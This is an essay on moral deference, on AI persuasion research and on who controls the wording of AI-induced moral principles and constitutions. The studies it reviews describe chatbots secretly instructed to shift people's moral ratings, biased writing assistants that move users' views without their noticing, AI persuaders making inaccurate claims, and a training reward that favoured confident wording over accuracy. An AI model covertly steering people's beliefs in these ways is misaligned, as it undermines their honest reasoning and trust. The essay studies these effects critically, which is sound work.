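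We ordinarily defer to experts in science. Most of us believe there are more than four phases of matter only because physicists say so. Yet it seems strange to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says it is. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has asked why, since if there are moral facts and some people know them better than others, deferring to those people ought to be as sensible as deferring to physicists.

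One explanation McGrath considers is that we have no independent way to identify moral experts. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have to use our own moral judgments to test a supposed moral expert. So we tend to trust people who agree with us, and we learn least from experts on the questions where we most need correction. People's ratings of GPT-4o and Appiah have the same limitation, because they also depend on the raters' own moral judgments. We also have less reason to trust professional philosophers about morality than physicists about physics, since the wording of a disease problem sways philosophers nearly as much as it sways other academics.

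Alison Hills objects to moral deference on different grounds. She argues that even if a reliable person's word gives us moral knowledge, it doesn't give us moral understanding. To understand why an act is wrong, we have to grasp the reasons that make it wrong, be able to explain them in our own words, and draw the right conclusions about similar cases. Hills thinks this matters because a good person acts for the right reasons and can justify what she does to others. Landes and colleagues list related objections, including that deference limits moral growth and is inauthentic.

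These are good reasons to want understanding, but they do not show that deferring is always wrong. Suppose a doctor must decide today whether to warn her patient's brother, and an ethics committee with a good record tells her that she should. If she can't yet see why, she should probably still warn him, because his life matters more than her moral development and she can work on understanding the reasons later. Deferring also makes sense for someone with reason to distrust her own judgment, perhaps because she stands to gain from one of the options.

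Principles complicate Hills's distinction, because someone who accepts a principle on authority can apply it correctly without understanding it. If the woman accepts the harm principle on an ethicist's word, she can use it to work out that the friend was right to report the fraud, and can explain that the report prevented serious harm. She might seem to understand the verdict. But she could not say why preventing harm should matter more than whether the victim could protect himself, or when the principle needed an exception.

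Landes and colleagues think deference to a language model is especially inappropriate because its advice comes from statistical patterns in text, not from concern for truth. That argument seems to rule out too much, since a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and we rightly rely on it because we have checked it against other measurements. McGrath makes the better objection that we have no comparable check on a model's moral reliability. The experiments with AdviceAI also suggest that many people would ignore a model's bad record even if they knew about it.

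Even justified deference defeats the purpose of asking the woman about an induced principle. If she accepts it because "ethicists agree", her answer mostly shows how much she trusts ethicists. Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people engage with advice before learning its source, though they warn that this raises questions about disclosure and manipulation. A model could tell her at the outset that it will name the principle's backers after she answers, then name them and ask again. Both answers would be worth recording. If she changed her mind, the model could ask whether the names led her to read the principle differently or just to trust it more.

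## What AI persuasion research adds

In most experiments described so far, people read a fixed wording and could not argue with it. A language model can answer a person's objections, adapt its text to information about that person, and try many wordings to find the one that people accept most. Research on AI persuasion has measured the effect of these abilities, but mostly on political opinions and in whole conversations, so only some of it applies to a one-sentence principle.

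### Information, personalisation and training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The models argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how many points various changes added to a model's effect on opinion.

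| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

To personalise the arguments, the researchers gave the models each participant's starting opinion and explanation of it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. No version increased persuasion by more than one point. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that a model will find the exact phrase that works on a particular person. But the models could adapt only their arguments, because the researchers had fixed the position they argued for. A model that infers a principle from someone's verdicts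 adapts the position itself, which could matter much more.

Of the eight strategies tested, giving facts made the clearest difference. Models told to give information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing did worse than that basic instruction. This is some evidence that a chatbot's influence does not come mainly from morally loaded language, although a model that devotes more of its response to values also has less room for facts.

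In one version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate when the model was told to give information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

### AI against human experts

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in typed conversations on policy questions, without telling participants whether their partner was human. AI moved opinions by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, 5.9 more than professional canvassers, and 4.6 more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

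The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, showing them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared (0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6) only when the researchers slowed it to human speed and cut its average reply from 294 words to about 50.

The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, which fits the 2025 finding about information. But the limits changed the length, speed and content of the replies at once, so the experiment cannot show that the number of claims alone made the difference.

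When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### What carries over to a single sentence

"Breaking a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm and otherwise wrong" is thirteen words long and contains no factual claim. A model that presents only this sentence lacks the advantage that let AI beat the debaters. Even the 200-word messages in the 2025 experiments, which moved opinions by about seven points, had room for several arguments. None of these figures therefore measures how far a model could raise acceptance of a principle through wording alone.

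Studies of AI persuasion become relevant once the woman with the five confidences can reply. If she hesitates over the harm principle, the model could respond with claims about how often inherited conditions go undiagnosed, how many lives early treatment saves and what medical guidelines recommend. Some of these might be good reasons to accept the principle, but she would struggle to tell which were true. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. If a developer then recorded only the principle and her "yes", nobody could tell whether she had accepted the principle as worded or been persuaded by the model's arguments for it.

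### A chatbot told to change moral ratings

One experiment has tested whether conversation changes moral judgments and included a follow-up. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral).

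After rating a scenario, the participant spoke to a chatbot for five minutes, read its typed replies and rated the scenario again. For four scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case, with secret instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four scenarios, a different chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 participants rated all the scenarios again.

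| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* of 0.181 for the immediate effect in both directions combined, but 1.576 for strictness and 0.735 for leniency. These figures are puzzling because a combined effect should not be so much smaller than both of its parts.

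The likeliest explanation is that these figures are the standard deviations of the changes, printed by mistake as effect sizes. When the same people give both ratings, *d* can be calculated as the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which equals the *t* statistic divided by the square root of the number of people. For the combined effect this gives

3.514 / √51 ≈ 0.49.

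For strictness, the average rise was 1.25 points, and the 1.576 reported as *d* appears to be the standard deviation. Dividing 1.25 by 1.576 gives a *d* of about 0.79 and a p-value of about 0.001, which matches the reported one. A *d* of 1.576 would give a *t* of about 8 and a p-value far below 0.001. The same correction puts the effect for leniency at 0.5 to 0.6, depending on which participants the analysis includes.

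On this reading, the immediate effects are moderate to large. After two weeks, the combined effect falls to 0.31 and the effect for strictness falls to 0.65. The claim that the effects strengthened over time seems to rest on the misprinted figures, since the researchers themselves found no significant difference between the ratings just after the conversation and those two weeks later.

A more serious difficulty is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Someone who rates a scenario 8 may be feeling unusually strict and would give it a 7 on another day. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale (except those already at 5), where they would tend to drift anyway.

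The way Teng and colleagues calculated the combined effect makes this worse. Suppose a participant rates two scenarios 3 and 7, and both drift one point towards the middle, to 4 and 6. If the chatbot had discussed them, both changes would count as persuasion, as a proportion of the first rating:

(1/3 + 1/7) / 2 ≈ 0.24.

In the neutral condition, a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative, so the same drift would give

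(1/3 − 1/7) / 2 ≈ 0.10.

The chatbot would appear to have persuaded the participant even if it had done nothing.

Teng and colleagues reply in their supplement by splitting the neutral scenarios into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below. Neither set changed significantly over the five minutes, and the scenarios that the chatbot discussed changed significantly more (p = 0.045 for leniency and 0.008 for strictness). This is a good answer for the immediate effect but a less convincing one for the follow-up. Over the two weeks, ratings of the high-rated neutral scenarios also fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered held steady. The researchers take this as evidence that persuasion lasted. But it also means that the difference in total change between the neutral and discussed scenarios was shrinking, and they do not compare the two from the first rating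 to the last.

Five minutes of thinking about both sides might have moderated people's judgments even without persuasion. The neutral conversations don't rule this out, because the chatbot was trying to change the rating in every conversation about a scenario. A new experiment could settle this by choosing the direction of persuasion at random, so that the chatbot sometimes tried to turn a 7 into an 8.

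Participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues also infer from this that the participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. That does not follow, since people can like someone who is openly arguing with them.

The study still suggests how a model could prepare someone to accept a principle. When arguing for strictness, the chatbot stressed foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences, and when arguing for leniency, it stressed motives, pressure and the chance to put things right. It was instructed to raise these points mainly through questions. A model could similarly ask the woman whether the business partner was able to protect himself before offering her the protection principle, so that she would read it with that consideration fresh in her mind. But this effect would come from the earlier conversation rather than the wording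 of the principle.

Participants' views on how severely the wrongdoers should be punished also showed little lasting change. A shift in one moral judgment therefore does not necessarily carry over to a related one, as the Spanish survey on free riding suggested.

### Assistants that suggest the words

A model can also influence people while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side, which affected both the opinions in their posts and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

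Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, also found that people's attitudes moved towards the position of an AI assistant that suggested text as they wrote. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants, who wrote about social issues such as the death penalty. According to Scientific American, attitudes shifted even among people who did not use the suggestions. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, most participants were unaware of the bias or its influence. Teng and colleagues, who cite the work, say that warning people beforehand did not prevent the shift.

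Warnings may work better when a model argues openly than when it finishes people's sentences. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT. The model was less persuasive to those who first read that its training data favoured sources from the opposing party. People may resist more when they have a specific reason to think the model is on the other side, and an assistant that finishes their sentences gives them less of an argument to resist.

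These experiments matter for systems that derive principles from people's written reasons, as Grounded Constitutional AI does. Suppose the woman begins to type "It was right to warn the brother because", and an assistant suggests "he had no way to protect himself". If she accepts the suggestion, the system will treat it as her reason and is more likely to write the protection principle, even though she has learned nothing new about the brother. The system could then quote the suggestion as her own words to support the principle, although a model supplied them.

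### The best of ten wordings

A developer who wants people to accept a principle can write several wordings, test each one and keep the most popular, without having to argue for the principle.

Suppose ten wordings of the harm principle have acceptance rates that are normally distributed, with a mean of 60 per cent and a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the largest of ten values drawn from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected acceptance rate of the best wording is

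60 + 1.54 × 5 ≈ 67.7 per cent.

| Number of wordings | Expected acceptance of the best (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 |
| 10 | 67.7 |
| 100 | 72.5 |

The assumed spread is reasonable. Two wordings drawn from it at random would differ by about 5.6 points, which is less than the difference of about nine points that corresponds to the corrected average for valence framing.

If the ten wordings mean the same thing, nearly eight more people in every hundred accept the principle without any new reason to. Otherwise, the search may just find the wording that commits people to least, such as "Preventing harm can outweigh privacy". Testing more wordings of one principle than of another can also make the first look more popular. If a developer tests ten wordings of the harm principle and one of the protection principle, and the typical wording of each appeals to 60 per cent of people,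 the harm principle will seem to lead by nearly eight points.

In practice the developer has to estimate the acceptance rates, and some wordings will do well by luck. If 100 people judge each wording, chance raises the standard deviation of the rates from 5 points to about 7. The top-scoring wording will appear to have an acceptance rate of about 71 per cent, but its true rate will be about 65.5 per cent on average. The search still improves acceptance, but by less than the developer's estimates suggest.

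The closest real test comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. At every turn, a second model, trained on past conversations to predict changes of opinion, chose the best of at least twelve possible replies. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were more alike. By the calculation above, a search gains less when the options vary less. However, the replies differed in content as well as wording, and among the open models the chosen replies made more factual claims.

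Training could also select for certain wordings without anyone intending it. Developers often train models to give answers that users approve of. If a model proposes principles and is rewarded when people accept them, the wordings that people accept more often will become more common, whatever the reason for their appeal.

Even a small advantage could build up. Suppose a model starts by using two equivalent wordings equally often, and that 60 per cent of people accept one and 68 per cent accept the other. If each round of training changes how often the model uses a wording in proportion to its acceptance rate, then after 20 rounds the ratio between them will be

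(0.68 / 0.60)²⁰ ≈ 12.

The model would use the more popular wording about 92 per cent of the time. Real training is more complicated, and the possible effect on moral principles is an inference, not an experimental finding.

A Google DeepMind study, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), found something similar with a different reward. The researchers trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own answers and received a reward for those it judged better argued, without any user feedback. During training, words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and the reward favoured them more than any other feature of style that the researchers measured.

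The model also became more consistent in hard dilemmas, where reversing the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3. But its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. The reward was meant for good arguments, but it partly favoured a confident manner of speaking. A reward for acceptance could easily do the same, since it depends directly on how people react to the words.

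### How the person describes the cases

People can also influence models. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested their model on requests for everyday advice before and after training. The share of answers that accepted the user's framing of the problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent, while the share that sided with whoever was telling the story hardly changed, from about 45 to 44 per cent.

Larger differences appear when researchers rewrite the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had four models, all since superseded, decide who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within the range of variation when the models judged the unchanged story more than once. Changing the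 point of view, for example by calling the narrator "the main person", altered 24.3 per cent.

That second figure probably overstates the effect of perspective, because the rewritten versions also dropped the forum's own vocabulary and the models received different instructions to match. Instructions matter a great deal. When the researchers varied only how they asked for a verdict, two of the structured formats produced the same verdict just 67.6 per cent of the time.

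Short additions to a story shifted the models' verdicts in a consistent direction. The models assigned the narrator more blame if the story included a line such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". They often also assigned more blame to narrators who insisted they had done nothing wrong. Some of this may be reasonable, because other people's opinions can be evidence about what happened.

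Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule to help others. They changed details that plainly can matter morally by stressing the good consequences, describing the suffering vividly, or turning strangers into family. Across 22 models, most of these changes made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. People in a small survey shifted by similar amounts, although they responded most to family ties and the models responded most to consequences. These shifts are not framing effects, because the content of the dilemmas changed.

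All three studies measured the models' own verdicts. When a model induces a principle, the person supplies the verdicts, but the model must decide which features of the cases explain them, usually from the person's description alone. The woman could describe the patient's brother in two ways, both true, without changing her verdict. If she calls him "a man who had no idea what was coming", his helplessness stands out, and the model may write the protection principle. If she calls him "a man who would have died", it may write the harm principle.

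Her choice of description could be a clue to what she cares about, in which case the model should respond to it. It could also be an accident of how she told the story that day. The model would then be turning a passing emphasis into a general rule, and she might well accept the rule because its wording is close to her own. A researcher could measure how often this happens by giving a model the same five verdicts with the cases described in two equally accurate ways, and counting how often it switched from one principle to the other.

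## Who controls the wording

Five parties can decide the wording of a principle. The person whose judgments it should fit describes the cases and may give reasons. The model writes the sentence, following the developer's instructions. A researcher who collects principles from many people may merge or shorten them. A public body, such as a regulator or an election office, can draft an official version or set rules for other drafters.

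The principle about confidences could pass through all five. Suppose the developer limits it to ten words, a researcher merges the result with another participant's statement about protecting people who cannot protect themselves, and a hospital regulator then adapts it for staff.

| Who sets the words | Wording | The friend who reports the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | It was right to warn him, because he would have died. | open |
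| The model | Breaking a confidence is right when it prevents serious harm and otherwise wrong. | right |
| The developer | Break a confidence only to prevent serious harm. | right, on the usual reading |
| The researcher | Break a confidence only to prevent serious harm to people who cannot protect themselves. | wrong |
| The regulator | Staff must not disclose confidential information except to prevent serious harm to vulnerable people. | open |

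Each change looks like routine editing but could affect whether the woman accepts the principle. She would probably recognise her own reason. The model's sentence covers many more cases, so it gives her more to object to. The developer's version is a command and may sound stricter. The researcher's version brings helpless people to mind, which may make it more appealing, but it reverses the verdict on the fraud. The regulator's version has official authority behind it and no longer applies to friends.

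The developer usually affects the most wording, because the developer's instruction applies to every principle the model writes, while the woman's description affects only one. Klingefjord and colleagues require that a resourceful third party find it hard to influence the values an AI system learns. But a developer is not a third party, so a process could meet that standard and still leave the developer in control.

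*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, objects that Anthropic alone decides what the constitution for its Claude models says, and that such a thorough document seems to settle questions the public should still be debating. The first objection seems stronger, because a shorter document would leave the same questions to the model's training, where the public could see even less of how the company had answered them.

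### How researchers edited the public's words

Anthropic has also tried letting the public write the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and submitted 1,127 of their own. Moderators reworded some submissions and removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and some that a constitution could not put into effect, leaving 275. After the vote, the researchers kept the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones and rewrote the results as instructions for choosing between two responses.

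To measure support, software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the estimated share of the second. The researchers kept statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. The lowest score on the list was 0.723, about what a statement gets if 85 per cent of each group agree with it.

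The merged statements may have had less support than that, because participants voted only on the separate ones. If 85 per cent of each group accept one statement and 85 per cent accept another, as few as 70 per cent may accept both. The merged statement would then score 0.70² = 0.49, well below the cut-off. With three statements, the score could fall to 0.30. The actual drop was probably much smaller, since people who accept one of two similar statements usually accept the other.

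The appendix to *Collective Constitutional AI* lists the statements that were merged. One merger combined a statement that the AI should discourage self-harm with another that it should not show people how to harm themselves. A voter could accept the first and still want a chatbot to answer a nurse's questions about methods of self-harm. Another merger treated "The AI should be fair" as part of "The AI must be fair and impartial", although some people think fairness sometimes requires taking a side.

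Rewriting changed some statements more than merging did. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the 75 final principles, one of which seems to have developed as follows.

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| As submitted | Never sexually harass |
| After moderation | The AI should never sexually harass users |
| In the constitution | Choose the response that is least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users |

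The first wording forbids harassing anyone, and the second protects only users. The third depends on what users would consider harassment, and it ranks two responses without ruling out either. Four principles in Anthropic's constitution also contain the phrase "least likely to be viewed as", so the editors may have borrowed it from there.

The researchers started the vote with 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They think it unlikely that these examples mattered much, since voters chose among 275 statements. However, at least nine of the 21 reappear in the final list, alone or merged with others, and five of those nine were based on Anthropic's constitution. Some of the public's principles were therefore in words that the researchers had supplied, though this does not show that the examples distorted anyone's opinion, since voters did endorse them.

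Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their choices introduced "researcher degrees of freedom". They tried to limit these by having three people merge statements independently and then agree on a result, and by changing as few words as possible. They also published the data and code, without which nobody else could trace these changes.

Kyrychenko and colleagues left this constitution out of their collection of principles, noting that researchers had created it by modifying the public's statements. They kept only the 20 original statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. To reduce the influence of researchers, they had a language model convert the whole collection into a standard form. They still kept some control over the wording, because they wrote the model's instructions and judged that 11.5 per cent of the results, about 21 of 185, needed changes by hand.

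### The control argument

These cases suggest a general argument about whoever chooses the words.

1. Several wordings fit the same judgments.
2. People accept some of these wordings more readily than others.
3. Someone must choose which wording a person sees.
4. So the chooser partly determines what the person accepts.

The first premise is hard to deny, because the woman's five verdicts fit more than one principle, and a model could word each principle in many equivalent ways.

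The second premise is true on average, but the size of the difference depends on what the person choosing the wording changes. Changing what the principle requires can affect acceptance by any amount. Switching between equivalent wordings usually has a smaller effect, judging by the experiments on valence framing. The premise may be false for a particular person, because someone with a settled view might give the same answer to every wording.

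The third premise is the weakest. Something has to settle the wording, but a lottery could do it, as one partly does in Inverse Constitutional AI. Suppose 60 per cent of people accept one wording and 70 per cent accept another. A developer who wants acceptance can get 70 per cent, and one who wants rejection can keep it to 60 per cent. A lottery gives 65 per cent on average, and nobody can use it to steer people towards acceptance or rejection, although somebody still decides which wordings go into the draw. A developer who doesn't know which wording is more popular also has influence without much control, but can find out by testing the wordings first.

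With these qualifications, the conclusion follows, but only for people whose answers depend on the wording. Choosing which principle people see probably influences them more than choosing how it is worded. Suppose that 70 of 100 people would accept the harm principle if they saw only that, and 70 would accept the protection principle if they saw only that. Then at least 40 would accept whichever one the model offered. These people would form one view of the friend who reports the fraud, or the opposite view, depending on someone else's choice.

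### Ballot questions

Election officials have long had the power to word ballot measures. In many American states, citizens vote directly on proposed laws, and most voters see only a short title and summary on the ballot. In California, the attorney general writes both. Fox and Hounds Daily's *Politics and the English Language at the Ballot Box* points out that this official is a partisan politician and that interest groups lobby for favourable wording. It also argues that a confusing label for a 2016 measure on bilingual education meant its backers didn't have to persuade voters. Other states give the task to a commission, the legislature or a government department.

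People who dislike a ballot measure's title can challenge it in court. In 2008, California's Proposition 8 sought to define marriage as between a man and a woman. The attorney general, Jerry Brown, first summarised it in roughly those words. After the state's supreme court ruled that same-sex couples could marry, he changed the title to say that the measure eliminated their right to marry. Its supporters sued and lost, because a court found that he had not abused his discretion. Under that standard, a court can reject a misleading title, but it doesn't choose the fairest of several accurate ones.

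The two descriptions of Proposition 8 emphasise different facts. Hastings and Cann tested a starker contrast in an experiment summarised in The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording*. They showed 828 people a ballot question on same-sex marriage titled either "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry" or "Protect Marriage". About 39 per cent voted yes with the first title and slightly more than 50 per cent with the second. If the groups were about equal in size, the 12-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

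Most of the difference came from people who abstained under one title and voted under the other. Few seem to have switched between yes and no. A model that offers only "accept" and "reject" could therefore make uncertain people look like supporters or opponents, while an "unsure" option would reveal their uncertainty. The change of title affected people without a college education much more than it affected graduates. The second title also contained very little information about what the measure would do, so the experiment measured the effect of missing information as well as emotive words.

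Voters in a real election have usually heard about a measure before they read its title. Box Turtle Bulletin (2008), a blog, reported a poll in which the wording of Proposition 8 made a difference mainly among the 30 per cent of likely voters who did not already know about it.

In an experiment published in 2015, the political scientist Craig Burnett and his co-author tested whether wording sways voters less when they know which interest groups support each side. The experiment covered same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion. In The Daily Signal's *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, Burnett says they chose these issues because they expected voters to be hard to sway on them, and that "simple changes to the text had significant impacts". The wording had a much smaller effect when participants also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed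 each side.

A voter who follows a trusted group's endorsement may be relying on the group's authority as uncritically as others rely on the measure's title. But she at least has information about the measure that the person who wrote the title did not control.

Burnett adds that we can never know for certain whether wording decided a real election, because we can't run the election twice. California came close to doing so in 2010. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* (Binder, Childers and Johnson, 2015) explains that a court ordered changes to the wording of two ballot measures, but Fresno County failed to make them. Voters there read the disputed wording while the rest of the state read the corrected version.

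Binder and colleagues found that the wording affected the vote on a little-noticed measure about the distribution of tax revenue. The wording had no statistically significant effect on the vote on a heavily campaigned measure to overturn the state's global-warming law. The study covered only two measures in one county, and the measures differed in more than the amount of campaigning, but the result agrees with the experiments.

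A person who reads an induced principle is more like a voter on the tax measure. Nobody has campaigned for or against the harm principle, and she may never have seen it before. Her five verdicts give her some independent information, but they don't help her choose between wordings that all fit them.

### When people see competing wordings

Campaigns may reduce the effect of wording because voters hear both sides. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested this in 2004. They objected that most framing experiments show each person only one frame, although politicians usually answer each other. In one experiment, they asked people whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. Some heard an appeal to free speech, others heard about the risk of violence, and others heard both. Those who heard only one side tended to move towards it, while those who heard both tended to answer in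 line with their own political values.

The two appeals raised different considerations, so the experiment tested emphasis frames. James Druckman, also in 2004, tested equivalent wordings, including those of the disease problem. He showed some participants the opposite wording after the first and had others discuss the problem in groups whose members had read different wordings. Both methods greatly reduced the framing effects and in some cases eliminated them.

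The two results have different explanations. Someone who reads both "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" can work out that they describe the same outcome. The woman could do the same if a model showed her two equivalent wordings of the harm principle. But people who hear about both free speech and violence must still decide which matters more, as she would if the model showed her the harm and protection principles with a reason for each.

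Competition between frames does not guarantee a fair result. In later experiments, Druckman and Dennis Chong found that a strong frame tends to beat a weak one when people see both. That is what we should want if people find the frame strong because it gives a good reason. But they may find it strong because it is vivid or familiar, and then showing both sides won't remove the bias.

### Whether choosing the words is manipulation

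The control argument shows that whoever chooses the wording has influence. Whether that influence is manipulation is a further question, and the answer depends on what manipulation is.

Cass Sunstein has defended the view that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflection. The word "betraying" seems to fit this account, because a reader may disapprove before she has thought about the act. But the account appears to cover too much. A clear typeface can also make a principle more acceptable without giving anyone a reason to accept it, and few of us would call that manipulative. The account also misses some clear cases. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants evidence that convinces Othello his wife has been unfaithful. This is manipulation, even though Othello reflects a great deal on the evidence.

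Another account says that manipulators misdirect people's reasoning. According to Robert Noggle, someone acts manipulatively when she tries to lead another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what she herself thinks they should be. Suppose a company that sells software for reporting misconduct wants people to accept the harm principle. It knows that many people would hesitate over the fraud, so it always illustrates the principle with the abused pupil. Everything it tells the woman is true, and she may reason carefully about it, but on Noggle's account the company is manipulating her because it picked the example to keep a relevant case out of her mind.

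A different developer might use the same example because it is the easiest to understand. The effect on acceptance would be the same, but this developer would not be manipulating anyone. The control argument therefore can't show that a developer is manipulating people, because its premises don't include the developer's reasons for choosing the example.

This distinction is hard to apply to language models. A model rewarded when people accept a principle could come to favour the pupil example over the fraud example without anyone intending it. On Noggle's account, perhaps nobody has then manipulated the woman, although she has overlooked the same case for much the same reason. We can still call the presentation misleading and hold the developer responsible for failing to check it. If the developer learns what is happening and leaves the reward unchanged because it likes the results, its conduct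 differs very little from the software company's.

The usual defence is that no presentation is neutral. Sunstein and Richard Thaler point out that a cafeteria has to put some food first, and customers tend to take more of whatever comes first. Hastings and Cann similarly say that any ballot title will have some frame. A model also has to use some words and may have to mention one example before others.

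This is correct, but it doesn't justify every choice of wording. All wordings may have some influence, but some may have less than others, and some reasons for choosing a wording are better than others. The cafeteria has to put something first, but it can still keep the fruit visible. We can also compare wordings without finding a neutral one. Explaining the harm principle with both the pupil and the fraud is less misleading than mentioning only the pupil, because the woman can then see a consequence she might reject.

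A useful test is whether those who chose the words could tell the woman their reason and still expect her to agree. The second developer could say that the pupil is the clearest example, but the company could hardly say that it used the pupil to keep her from thinking about the fraud. The test misses some cases, because people sometimes keep following advice from a source they have good reason to distrust.

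### Ways to share control

The most direct remedy is to let the person write the principle, but many people find this difficult. When Huang and colleagues ran trials without example statements, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the project. The researchers added examples, and some of those became part of the constitution. The woman could instead edit a model's draft, which is easier but leaves her starting from the model's choice of words. She may also be less critical of a sentence once she regards it as hers, just as people were less critical of their own arguments about logic problems. So the model should still ask her what the edited version implies about the fraud.

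Showing several wordings together has better evidence behind it, since Druckman's experiments tested almost exactly this. It takes longer to read, and someone still has to pick the wordings. If a model can make a principle abstract or specific, emotive or plain, attributed to the person or not, and sourced or unsourced, there are 16 versions and 120 possible pairs. Two mild versions would not show how people would respond to a harsher one. The best pair is probably the two versions that a developer most expects people to answer differently.

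A third approach is to have each opposing side draft a wording. Sniderman and Theriault's results support it, and many states already print arguments for and against each measure in a guide for voters. But the result may depend on which side writes better, and both sides may leave out a third possibility. The view that breaking a confidence is right only to protect life or health also fits all five verdicts, but advocates of the harm and protection principles would have no reason to mention it. It is also unclear who the sides would be when the subject is one woman's moral views. One model could argue for each principle in turn, but the same developer would then write the instructions for both sides.

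Giving the job to a neutral drafter who follows published rules avoids this contest. For principles, the rules might require the drafter to describe an act before condemning it, use about the same number of words for each alternative, and state the verdict on at least one disputed case. Experience with ballots suggests that such rules prevent the worst wordings but leave a good deal of discretion. Many states forbid argumentative ballot titles, but Hastings and Cann observe that people disagree about what counts as argumentative.

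Testing can settle some of these disagreements. Before a Pennsylvania vote on the governor's emergency powers, Republican officials complained that the state's wording of two questions was biased. The pollster Berwood Yost designed an experiment that randomly showed people either the official wording of one question or a plain-language alternative. A difference between the groups would show that the choice of wording mattered to the result, though not which wording was fairer. A developer could run the same kind of test on a principle before using it.

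The easiest remedy is to disclose the instructions and the rejected wordings. Anthropic published some of the public's statements that it had left out of the constitution. Some had little support, such as "AI should not give advice". Others conflicted with each other and divided the two opinion groups. For example, one put the common good before individual rights, and another put individual liberty before collective welfare. Readers can therefore see that the public's constitution leaves out a question on which the public disagreed.

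Disclosure's main weakness is that few people read what is disclosed. In a follow-up to the 2015 ballot experiment, the researchers placed a prominent link to the full text of each measure just below the summary, and only 6 per cent of participants clicked on it. Disclosure is more likely to help journalists and researchers, who can compare many versions and complain on everyone's behalf. To help the woman herself, the model would have to show the most important rejected wording on the same screen as the wording it chose.

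None of these remedies shows that people accept the finished text. Bell and colleagues say that their system produces only candidate constitutions, which people should discuss and ratify, and that it has no way to ratify them. Before training a model on one of these constitutions, developers should check with the people affected that it reflects their values.

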